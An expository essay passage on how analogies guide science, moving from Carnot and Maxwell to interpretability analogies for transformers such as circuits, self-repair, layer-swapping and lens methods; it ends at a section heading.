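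A waterfall can supply only so much power, whatever machine it drives. Carnot concluded that the work an engine can get from heat is similarly limited, whatever substance the engine uses. His argument went beyond the analogy. An ideal engine can run in reverse and lift caloric back to the hot side, much as a pump lifts water. If another engine got more work out of the same fall of caloric, part of that work could run the ideal engine in reverse and return the caloric to the hot side. The rest of the work would come from nothing, which Carnot ruled out as perpetual motion.

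The maximum is real. In modern notation, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

$$\frac{W}{Q_h} = 1 - \frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

where $W$ is the work, $Q_h$ is the heat taken in, and $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the hot and cold temperatures, measured from absolute zero. An ideal engine working between 500 and 300 kelvin turns 40 of every 100 joules of heat into work and releases the other 60. According to the caloric theory, all 100 should have come out at the bottom. In the 1840s James Joule and others showed that heat and work convert into each other, so caloric could not exist. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson then rebuilt Carnot's argument without it. In their version, an engine that beat the maximum could make heat flow from cold to hot with nothing driving it.

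Carnot treated one part of the comparison as neutral. A waterfall's power is proportional to its height. He asked whether an engine's power is likewise proportional to the difference in temperature, or whether a fall from 100°C to 50°C yields a different amount from a fall from 50°C to 0°C. By the modern formula, 100 joules of heat yield at most 13.4 joules of work in the higher fall and 15.5 in the lower one. Carnot also concluded that the lower fall yields more, but Gentner and Jeziorski note that he relied on other scientists' questionable data.

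Carnot's result survived partly because something does pass through an ideal engine unchanged, though it is not heat, as he believed, but heat divided by absolute temperature, now called entropy. In the example, 100/500 and 60/300 are both 0.2. Multiplying 0.2 by the fall of 200 kelvin gives the 40 joules of work, as the waterfall analogy suggests.

Engineers could also measure temperatures and work without believing in caloric, so Carnot's claim that the maximum work depends only on the two temperatures still made sense after caloric was abandoned. But the measurements available to Carnot did not reveal the false part of his theory, because engines of the time turned only a few per cent of their heat into work, and the heat that came out was nearly equal to the heat that went in. Some later passages of his book are wrong as a result. The theory's success may even have prolonged the error.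 In 1849 Thomson knew of Joule's experiments but hesitated to abandon caloric, because Carnot's reasoning seemed to depend on it.

### Maxwell's fluid and vortices

James Clerk Maxwell used two analogies to develop his theory of electricity and magnetism. In *On Faraday's Lines of Force*, presented in 1855 and 1856, he compared an electric field to an imaginary fluid that can't be compressed. A charge corresponds to a source of fluid, and the strength of the field to the speed of the flow. The same amount of fluid must cross every sphere centered on the source each second, so at twice the distance it flows a quarter as fast, just as the force between two charges falls to a quarter when the distance between them doubles. Maxwell warned readers that the fluid was only a collection of imaginary properties, which he used to make the mathematics easier to picture.

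His second analogy was a more serious proposal about the ether. In *On Physical Lines of Force* (1861–62), he pictured a magnetic field as tiny vortices that spin faster where the field is stronger. Neighbouring vortices that spin in the same direction would rub against each other, so he put small rolling particles between them, like the idle wheels between gears. A flow of these particles corresponded to an electric current.

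Maxwell then supposed that the vortices were elastic. In that case the particles could shift slightly even in an insulator, where no current can flow steadily. He added a term for this shift, the displacement current, to his equations. According to Bartha, scholars still dispute how much the analogy contributed to this step. In modern notation, the equation for a magnetic field became

$$\nabla \times \mathbf{B} = \mu_0 \mathbf{J} + \mu_0 \varepsilon_0 \frac{\partial \mathbf{E}}{\partial t}$$

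where $\mathbf{B}$ is the magnetic field, $\mathbf{J}$ is the ordinary current, $\mathbf{E}$ is the electric field, and $\mu_0$ and $\varepsilon_0$ are constants that experimenters can determine with electrical equipment. The last term is the new one. It says that a changing electric field produces a magnetic field, as a current does.

An elastic medium can carry waves, and in Maxwell's medium their speed is $1/\sqrt{\mu_0 \varepsilon_0}$. In 1856, Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had compared the electrostatic force of a stored charge with the magnetic effect of discharging it. From their result, Maxwell calculated a speed of 310,740 kilometres per second. Hippolyte Fizeau had measured the speed of light as 314,858 kilometres per second, only 1.3% higher. Maxwell concluded that light consists of waves in the same medium that produces electric and magnetic effects.

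Nobody could observe the vortices or rolling particles in Maxwell's model. But the speed of the model's waves depended only on an electrical measurement that did not involve light, so Maxwell could test it against a measurement of the speed of light that did not involve electricity. The two numbers could easily have disagreed. In 1865 he derived the equations again without the vortices and particles. He still believed in an ether, but physicists kept his equations when they later abandoned the ether.

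### Whether experiments make an analogy safe

Unlike the cases of Carnot and Maxwell, alchemy suggests that an analogy can do harm even when experiments follow. The alchemists did a great deal of experimental work and discovered useful compounds and alloys, but their theory allowed so many kinds of resemblance that a failed attempt to make gold gave them little reason to drop any particular one.

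Nineteenth-century research on spectra is a closer test. A heated gas gives off light at certain frequencies, seen as separate lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes how some physicists compared atoms with tuning forks and searched the lines for the patterns that vibrating objects produce. A vibrating string, for example, can sound at whole-number multiples of its lowest frequency.

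In 1871 George Johnstone Stoney found what looked like harmonics in the spectrum of hydrogen. Three of its visible lines have frequencies extremely close to the ratio 20:27:32. On the same scale, however, a fourth visible line falls at 30.24, which is not a whole number. The analogy between atoms and tuning forks also set no limit on the size of the whole numbers, so a physicist who tried large enough ones could fit almost any set of lines. Arthur Schuster later compared the lines of several elements with what chance would produce and found no good evidence for harmonics. Quantum theory, in which atoms do not behave like tuning forks, provided the correct explanation.

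Stoney's measurements were accurate but a weak test, because he could choose the whole numbers after seeing the lines. Maxwell could not adjust the speed of his waves, since Weber and Kohlrausch had already fixed it. An experiment protects researchers from a bad analogy only if the analogy leads to a prediction that could fail and the researchers would notice the failure. Carnot's work on engines did not meet the second condition for caloric. The encyclopedia, quoting Nancy Stepan, also warns that a misleading analogy can become entrenched when it leads researchers to "construct… data that conform to it".

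Histories of science make analogies look more reliable than they are, because historians have more reason to write about Kepler and Maxwell than about forgotten scientists whose analogies led nowhere. Even a famous, successful analogy can be partly wrong. *The Material Theory of Induction* describes how Galileo compared the moon's surface with the Earth's. The comparison led him to conclude correctly that the moon has mountains, but the moon's low regions also looked like seas, and they contain no water.

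One way to avoid this bias is to observe scientists before anyone knows who will succeed. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar did this in microbiology laboratories, and Gentner and colleagues report that the laboratories that made the most progress used a wide variety of analogies. Nearly all were close comparisons, such as one between two similar organisms. Gentner and colleagues suggest that close analogies help fill in an established theory, while distant ones, such as Kepler's, help create a new one. Dunbar's observations therefore provide little evidence about how often distant analogies succeed, and a few famous cases cannot show this either.

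## The transformer as a line of people asking questions

Interpretability researchers also use distant analogies. One of the most detailed, from *An Analogy for Understanding Transformers* (McDougall, 2023), compares a transformer to a line of people who each hold one word of a text, with the first word at the back. Each person knows their own word and position and has to guess the word held by the person in front. The person at the front has to guess a word that nobody holds yet, as a language model does when it continues a text.

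People can shout questions, but only those standing behind them can hear. Each listener decides whether to reply and what to say, and then forgets the question, so information only moves forwards. People also think privately about what they have heard, and can use it in later questions and answers.

| In the line | In the transformer |
|---|---|
| A person | The residual stream at one position |
| The person's word and place in line | The starting vector, with information about word order |
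| A question shouted to everyone behind | An attention head's query |
| Whether a listener replies | How well the listener's key matches the query |
| What the listener says | The value that the head copies forward |
| Private thought and memory | A feed-forward layer |
| Using one answer to ask a better question | Later layers reading what earlier layers added |
| The final guess | The probabilities for the next token |
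| Swapping a person for their counterpart in another line | Activation patching |

This mapping is most useful for its rules about who can know what. Nobody can learn from the people in front or pass on an answer they haven't yet received. Both rules hold in a transformer, because a head copies only from the current and earlier positions and a layer reads only what earlier layers have written. Other parts of the mapping fit less well. For example, the people can all stay silent, but softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so the head always copies something.

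### Solving a puzzle with the line

McDougall thinks a major advantage of the analogy is that it turns the search for a circuit into a puzzle. One puzzle is to continue "John and Mary went to the shops, John gave a bag to". The line has twelve people, and the last, who holds the final "to", should guess "Mary". McDougall suggests working backwards from the person who has to guess, and as a hint asks who is in a good position to learn that "John" occurs twice.

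It can't be the first John, who would have to hear about the second one from somebody in front. The second John, who is eighth in line, can find out by asking. That leads to a solution in three steps:

1. The eighth person asks whether anybody behind holds the same word. The first person replies, "I do, and I'm first in line."
2. The twelfth person asks whether anybody knows of a repeated name. The eighth replies, "Yes, the one that the first person holds."
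3. The twelfth person asks for a name, but not that one. The third person replies, "Mary."

The eighth person can't answer the second question before hearing the answer to the first, so the steps have to happen in this order. For a real transformer, this suggests that one group of heads detects the repetition at the second "John" and two groups in later layers use the result at the final "to". A researcher can test each part of this hypothesis by patching.

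The rules also allow other solutions. The twelfth person could ask everyone for names, hear "John", "Mary" and "John", and work out privately which name came up only once. Only an experiment can show which solution training produced. McDougall already knew the answer, because other researchers had published the circuit the year before. The match between the puzzle and the circuit is good evidence that the analogy helps people understand a known result, but not evidence that it would have led anyone to discover it.

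### The circuit in GPT-2 small

The published circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Like McDougall's puzzle-solver, they worked backwards from the output. Their main tool was path patching, a form of activation patching that changes a component's output only along a chosen route to a later component. They found 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes:

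| Class of heads | What they do in the example | Counterpart in the line |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position | Step 1 |
| Previous token | Copy "John" to the word after the first "John" | Asking who is directly behind |
| Induction | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first, which also gives its position | Another way to do step 1 |
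| S-inhibition | At the final "to", read from the second "John" and steer later heads away from the repeated name | Step 2 |
| Name mover | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output | Step 3 |
| Negative name mover | Attend to names and lower their scores | None in the solution |
| Backup name mover | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are ablated | None in the solution |

The circuit contains all three steps of the puzzle in the right order, and the content of the replies matches too. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name appeared in a different position. This lowered the score difference between the two names at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the drop was less than 8% as large. The heads mostly pass on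 the repeated name's position, as the eighth person does in step 2.

A person solving the puzzle would probably never think of the negative name movers, though, because they make the right answer less likely. Working out what the people in the line need to do gives a set of roles sufficient for the task. But training can also produce heads that the task does not seem to need, and the puzzle gives no reason to look for them.

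Wang and colleagues measured the circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it performs the task by itself. In the full network, the correct name scored 3.56 higher than the other name on average, which makes it about 35 times as probable. When they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average, the difference changed by 0.46, so the circuit preserved 87% of it. But a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full network, so measuring faithfulness could not reveal that those heads were missing.

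For that reason they also tested completeness, by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full network and comparing the results. The two agreed well when the researchers removed random sets of heads or one whole class. But when they searched for the sets that caused the most disagreement, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the original score difference, and they acknowledged that the circuit fails this test.

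Their account correctly predicted that if the network finds the answer by ruling out repeated names, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the network ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another "John" instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. Anyone who had solved the puzzle with the line of people could have made the same prediction.

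Later tests of the circuit have been less favourable. In a comment on *Some Lessons Learned from Studying Indirect Object Identification*, a companion post to the paper, one of the researchers reported results from a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the hypothesis implies that this makes no difference. In this test, the circuit preserved 50% of the score difference on average, with very large variation between sentences, and only 22% when the test also restricted which routes through the feed-forward layers could carry information. The post suggests that the model may use somewhat different circuits for different sentence templates, and that the published circuit is the most active on average.

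The score difference also compares only two names, so it doesn't show whether the network would have chosen another word. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of such sentences right, against 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' two-name comparison. Competition from other words probably explains much of the gap.

Wang and colleagues chose this task partly because it has clear steps, and they call such work "streetlight interpretability". Those clear steps are also why the analogy fits the task well. People in a line tend to solve problems by asking a few clear questions, but much of what a language model does may consist of many small statistical influences that a short conversation couldn't represent.

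### When removing somebody changes nothing

McDougall also uses the line to explain how researchers narrow down a circuit. McDougall reasons that if they delete one person's memory and the result stays the same, that person must not have been important.

This is a mistake even about people. Suppose two people know that the answer is "Mary", and either would say so. Deleting either person's memory changes nothing, but deleting both leaves the question unanswered. By McDougall's rule, neither person was important. The rule works only if nobody else can supply what the missing person would have said.

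GPT-2 small does not meet that condition. To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated the three they had found, all at once. The score difference fell by only 5%, although the network should have lost its ability to produce the name. They then looked for heads that now affected the output directly, and labelled the eight strongest as backup name movers. In the intact network, four of these heads had closely resembled name movers, two had attended to both names equally, and two had copied the wrong name.

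The feed-forward layers in the same study are an even simpler example. The network still performed well when the researchers ablated any one of them except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they ablated all the later ones together.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the name mover experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. In their version, the score difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the two separate ablations. If the two groups had worked independently, the combined damage would have equaled that sum.

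McDougall mentions backup heads only in a footnote, as one of four details left out of the diagram for brevity, and says these details also fit the analogy. Backup heads do fit, since we can easily imagine people who speak up when nobody else answers. But if the line contains such people, the rule about deleting memories is wrong.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, point out that conclusions from activation patching usually assume that the patch does not activate a dormant parallel circuit. They criticise Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumptions behind their circuit. The criticism seems a little harsh, because Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, reported them prominently and designed the completeness test in response.

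### Self-repair in larger models and ordinary text

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen activations to zero. The analogy of a line of people makes this guess attractive. McDougall compares dropout to making people forget things at random during training, which encourages them to find more reliable ways to communicate.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model, on 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They ablated one whole layer at a time, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and compared the layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the layer itself adds to the score of the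 predicted word. The total effect is how much that score changes after the layer is ablated and the rest of the network responds.

If a layer adds 2 to the score of "baseball", removing it should lower the score by at least 2, and by more if later layers depend on it. McGrath and colleagues usually found a smaller drop. When they removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feed-forward layers, which normally push the score of the most likely word down, also pushed less. In the middle of the network, these changes together offset about 70% of the loss. Compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed.

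The Hydra is a mythical monster that grows new heads when somebody cuts one off. McGrath and colleagues admit that the name isn't quite accurate, since the compensation is incomplete and sometimes only one other head grows in importance.

Factual prompts are a narrow test, and removing a whole layer is a drastic intervention. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads while models processed ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the models. They defined

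$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's score and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several model families. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that a head's average is a poor guide to any particular case. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

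Rushing and Nanda don't conclude that ablation is useless. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head often still stands out after most of its effect has been repaired. Ablation is most misleading for borderline components and for narrow tasks where the repair is nearly complete.

### The part that the analogy leaves out

Before each layer, and again before the final scores, a transformer rescales the residual stream. McDougall says this step, called layer normalisation, has no real parallel in the line. In a footnote, McDougall suggests it might resemble lowering the volume of people's thoughts, but calls this a stretch and adds that the step mainly helps with training and isn't conceptually important.

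Rushing and Nanda found that it does part of the repair. The final normalisation divides the stream by a number $S$, which is proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number $S'$, which amplifies everything that remains. If no later layer responds at all, the change in the correct token's score is

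$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose the correct token scores 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The amplification adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30, and the loss of the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The score falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the 0.51 loss.

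For one head in Pythia-160M, a small research model, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and on all of them with zero ablation. Across many layers, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though Rushing and Nanda consider this figure rough because the measurements are noisy.

The effect of normalisation seems to depend on the experiment. Gong and colleagues repeated their ablations with the normalisation factors fixed, and the backup name movers kept about 80% of the increase in their importance. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalisation. But they replaced a signal with its opposite, which doesn't necessarily shrink the stream, so their result doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's.

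McDougall deserves credit for listing normalisation under the heading "Places Where the Intuition Fails". In the same part of the post, McDougall warns that brains probably don't use superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and that the analogy should not make readers overestimate how much transformers resemble human minds or expect their algorithms to be easy for people to understand. The analogy is not solely to blame for the low opinion of normalisation, because researchers often ignore that step in their equations too. However, none of these warnings covers the rule about deleting memories, and readers who took normalisation to be a technical detail would have missed one reason the rule fails.

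### Whether backup heads respond to a loss

Comparing backup heads to people who step in for a missing colleague can also mislead, because it suggests the heads detect that something has gone wrong. Rushing and Nanda write that they initially assumed models were repairing themselves intentionally, and that the discovery about normalisation made them more cautious.

Other kinds of repair don't require detection either. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a score, and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7. If a researcher removes the first, the second has nothing to respond to, and the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons that behave like this. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) reports that the negative name movers do too. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers of GPT-2 small predict a second "love", and one of the negative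 heads suppresses it, which makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about John and Mary, the same head suppresses "Mary" because the name movers are promoting it. When researchers ablate the name movers, the suppression weakens. The two negative heads account for 39% of the self-repair in this task.

The backup name movers, by contrast, begin to copy the name more strongly. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many heads can perform the same task, and that the first one to perform it removes the signal that it still needs doing. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to move names, which supports this explanation. The backups also move names in some ordinary text without any ablation. But previous token and induction heads don't seem to have backups, so the explanation can't apply to every kind of head.

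Ahmad and colleagues tested whether such components switch on after a loss or respond gradually all the time. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two, because it compares only two states of the network. They instead varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal from 1, its normal value, through 0, where it favours neither answer, to −1, where it favours the wrong answer as strongly as it had favoured the right one. They then fitted a straight line to each later component's contribution:

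$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

If own is 0.3 and $\gamma$ is −0.2, the component contributes 0.1 in the intact network, 0.3 when the signal is neutral and 0.5 when it is reversed. The component was already responding to the signal in the intact network, but a researcher who saw only the first two numbers might conclude that a dormant backup had switched on.

In GPT-2 small, they varied the output of two name movers and examined the ten heads in later layers. Seven fitted the line, including five backup name movers, and all seven had a negative $\gamma$. Two of the others barely responded, and one followed a curve. The evidence is better for a gradual response than for an exactly straight line, since a slightly curved function predicted the intermediate values more accurately in their tests on larger models. Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant, but their measurements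 also point to a gradual response. The backups already contributed 0.57 in the intact network, and contributed more as the researchers removed more name movers. They are more like people who speak more quietly when somebody else is already giving the answer than like understudies waiting for an actor to fall ill.

### Finding the backups

If a backup contributed nothing in the intact network, testing components one at a time would not find it. Gong and colleagues proved that such a component can look identical to an irrelevant one in its activations, gradients and the effect of ablating it. Researchers have to remove the main components first and then measure how much more each remaining one matters.

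They used this method to rank the heads of GPT-2 small, without using any information about which heads were the known backups. The ranking placed a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. They then ablated the name movers and held the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs so they could not compensate. The score difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they held eight random heads instead.

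The method also suggests that the published circuit is still incomplete. Gong and colleagues compared how much the circuit and the full network each changed when they removed the name movers. The two changes differed by 0.30 for the published circuit, and by 0.24 after they replaced its backup heads with the eight that their method ranked highest. In all eight of the other models they tried, the method added more useful heads than random selection did. But across twelve tests on different mechanisms, the average correlation between its scores and how much repair each head actually performed was only 0.12.

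## Layers as painters sharing a canvas

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett et al., 2024) also uses a line of people, but each person is a painter who stands for a layer rather than a position in the text. A canvas moves along the line. Some painters are good at birds and others at wheels, and each either adds a few strokes or passes the canvas on unchanged. The canvas stands for the residual stream, and the strokes for what a layer adds to it.

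The analogy suggests that if the painters all understand paintings in the same way, the line should still work when a painter is missing, when two trade places, or even when everybody paints at once. Sun and colleagues tested these predictions on trained networks.

The project, however, began with the question of whether several layers could merge into one. A colleague, Owen He, suggested the painter analogy after seeing some early results, so the results that inspired it can't also count as successful predictions from it.

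### Turning the questions into experiments

The main models were Llama2-7B, a Meta language model with 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24. For Llama2, the researchers changed only which layers ran and in what order, not the weights. They used five benchmarks, covering science exams, common sense, ambiguous pronouns, word prediction and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They rescaled the scores so that guessing scored 0 and the intact model scored 1. The usual BERT evaluation includes some extra training, which could let the model adapt to the altered layers, so the Llama2 results show the effect of the change more directly.

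| Question about the painters | Intervention | Result in Llama2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Do they share a vocabulary? | Skip one layer, or swap two neighbours | Little damage, except near the two ends |
| Does the line need all of them? | Skip a block of middle layers | Scores fall gradually as the block grows |
| Do the middle painters all do the same thing? | Replace the middle layers with copies of the centre one | Scores soon fall to the level of guessing |
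| Does their order matter? | Run the middle layers in reverse or random order | Gradual decline, but better than skipping them |
| Can they work at the same time? | Give the middle layers the same input and average their outputs | Gradual decline, except on maths, where it is steep |
| Does another round help? | Feed that average back in, for three passes in total | Better than a single pass |

The residual stream helps to explain why swapping neighbours does so little damage. If two layers add $F_1$ and $F_2$ to a stream $h$, the normal and swapped orders give

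$$h + F_1(h) + F_2\big(h + F_1(h)\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad h + F_2(h) + F_1\big(h + F_2(h)\big)$$

Swapping two consecutive layers in a residual network gives the same result if neither layer's addition depends on what the other wrote. Even if there is some dependence, most of each layer's input is still $h$, as in the original order. In a network without residual connections, the two orders would give $F_2(F_1(h))$ and $F_1(F_2(h))$, and nothing in training would encourage the second layer to work on the first layer's input.

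The experiments were useful because they could have contradicted the analogy. If each layer had used its own code, swapping neighbours would have ruined the output. Replacing layers with copies of the centre layer was the most damaging change, far worse than skipping the same layers. This contradicts a natural inference from the analogy, that painters who share a vocabulary and can each be absent must all be doing the same job. Sun and colleagues found that repeated copies push the stream away from the values that later layers normally receive, as if one painter kept adding wheels to the same car.

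Comparing the interventions also made the results more informative. "Gradual decline" is a vague outcome, and the researchers didn't specify in advance how steep a decline would count against the analogy. But the model did better with layers in the wrong order than without them, which shows that layers still contribute something useful when they run out of order.

### Another round of painting

The last experiment in the table came most directly from the analogy. A wheel painter might add wheels only after seeing the body of a car. If all the painters work at once, the wheel painter sees no body in the first round, so a second round should help. It did, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers running in parallel.

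There is a simpler possible explanation, though. Averaging the outputs of $M$ layers produces

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} F_i(h)$$

so each layer contributes only $1/M$ of its usual amount. With nine layers in parallel, one round adds a ninth of the normal total and three rounds add about a third. More layers would then need more rounds, even if no layer were waiting for another's work. Adding the contributions together without dividing by $M$ would help to separate the two explanations. The analogy makes this problem easy to miss, because painters who work at the same time don't dilute each other's paint.

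### Why maths suffers most

Maths and abstract reasoning scores fell fastest under most of the changes. In one problem about buying three sets of clothes, the parallel version of Llama2-7B set up the right calculations but miscalculated three times $16.50 as $50.50 and three times $42 as $142. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning, like painting a precise architectural scene, needs steps in a particular order, while common-sense tasks are more like a collage.

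This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Skipping layers also hurt maths most, even though it leaves the remaining layers in order. Arithmetic may be more fragile, since one wrong digit spoils an answer, whereas a small disturbance may not change a multiple-choice answer.

### Different jobs at different depths

The painters near the ends of the line are harder to replace. In Llama2-13B, which has 40 layers, Sun and colleagues found that activations fall into about four groups: the first layer, the next three, a large middle group and the last one or two. Mistral-7B behaved much like Llama2, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order.

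In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024), Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark deleted single layers and swapped adjacent ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, and in the middle of the network swapping did less harm than deleting, which fits the painter analogy. But removing the first layer was catastrophic in every model. They think this layer is part of the step that turns tokens into vectors, so without it the rest of the network receives input unlike what it was trained on.

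They propose four overlapping stages. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next ones build features of the text. Later layers turn those features into predictions, and the last ones suppress unlikely words. As partial support, they found that attention to the previous five tokens is strongest in early layers. If they are right, we can infer something about a painter's job from their place in the line, which the picture of a uniform middle group leaves out.

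### A guess refined layer by layer

The later stages resemble another common picture of a transformer, in which the network makes a rough guess at the next word and each layer improves it. A technique called the logit lens, which a blogger introduced in 2020, tries to read out the guess at each stage. It takes the stream after some layer and skips straight to the end of the network:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

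Here Norm is the final normalisation and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns the stream into a score for every token. For the text "She praised the Nobel Peace", the lens might give "talks" a score of 6 and "Prize" a score of 5 halfway through the model's layers. If the next layer adds 3 to the score for "Prize", the top guess changes from "talks" to "Prize".

The lens works reasonably well on GPT-2, but *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that it is misleading in other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top guess was often the word the model had just read. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it consistently favoured some words over others, and the average of its predictions differed from the average of the model's final predictions by 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions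 of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

One cause is that later layers may add roughly the same vector on every input. Suppose they always subtract 10 from the score of "the". The lens leaves out this subtraction, so it shows "the" as the top prediction even when the network is very unlikely to output it. Another cause is that layers represent the same information in different directions, so the final matrix decodes earlier streams incorrectly.

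Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for both:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ stands in for the constant additions, and the matrix $A_\ell$ translates layer $\ell$'s directions into the final layer's. The researchers train both, separately for each layer, to match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens had much less bias and predicted text better.

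The need for a translator suggests that the painters only partly share a vocabulary. Their vocabulary seems to change gradually from layer to layer, since a translator trained on one layer usually works on nearby layers with little loss but does worse on layers whose activations are less similar.

The tuned lens is a kind of probe, so it might find information that the network doesn't use. To check this, Belrose and colleagues erased directions from the stream of Pythia-410M. At the layer they highlight, the directions whose erasure most changed the lens's output also tended to be the ones that most changed the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. They also tested the idea of refinement without a lens. For every layer of Pythia-6.9B, in at least 95% of cases, the layer's addition pointed partly in a direction that reduces prediction error. The alignment was weak but much stronger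 than chance.

The meaning of an early "guess" is less clear. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to Pythia-6.9B and found that over 75% of the top guesses after the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of the final predictions. Later layers changed about 80% of these early guesses. However, the tuned lens is trained to match the final prediction, so it will favour common words when the activations provide little other information. The result shows that early activations contain little information about the next word, but doesn't establish that the network is guessing common words.

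A patching experiment gives better evidence of stages. Gupta and colleagues took the activation at the answer position from a question about whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered A, B, C or D when they did this in early layers, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers, because the activation there already encoded the kind of answer to give.

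### Whether later layers build on earlier ones

Painters might add details that depend on earlier painters' work, or they might each touch up a nearly finished picture. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much each later layer's addition changed. The additions changed a lot when the skipped layer was in the first half of the model and much less when it was in the second, although skipping a second-half layer still affected the current prediction. The later layers seem to make largely independent adjustments to that prediction, which fits the idea that painters can work in any order, at least in the second half of the model.

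The painters share one canvas, but a transformer has a separate stream at each position. In the same study, Csordás and colleagues therefore also skipped layers at earlier positions and looked for effects on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later positions, except for a few layers at the very top. A researcher thinking only of a single canvas would have no reason to run this test.

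If solving a problem means building one result on another, harder problems should rely more on later layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this with maths problems of increasing difficulty or questions that required more steps, though they used only 20 examples per level. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar pattern in Qwen-2.5 models. They looked for the depth at which layers stop mostly erasing what is in the stream and start strengthening it. On school maths, the change came about three quarters of the way through both a 7-billion-parameter model (after 21 of 28 layers) and a 32-billion-parameter one (after 47 of 64). Training for long reasoning didn't increase the proportion. Their measures based on the logit lens were less stable, and for one model put the change at layer 1 on one benchmark but at layers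 20 and 24 on two others.

Gupta and colleagues argue that depth does vary with difficulty, because the tuned lens can decode words such as "the" at earlier layers than nouns and verbs. These findings are compatible, since an answer may be readable early while the remaining layers continue to process it.

The conflict is more direct for questions with two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Colosseum stands. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) reports that lower layers find the intermediate answer (Italy) and upper layers use it to find the final one. When a model failed, copying a later activation back into an earlier layer often produced the right answer, which suggests that the model had run out of layers. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) suggests instead that the copied activation makes the model more likely to recall the final answer, which would not require a strict sequence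 of steps.

### Skipping and repeating layers on purpose

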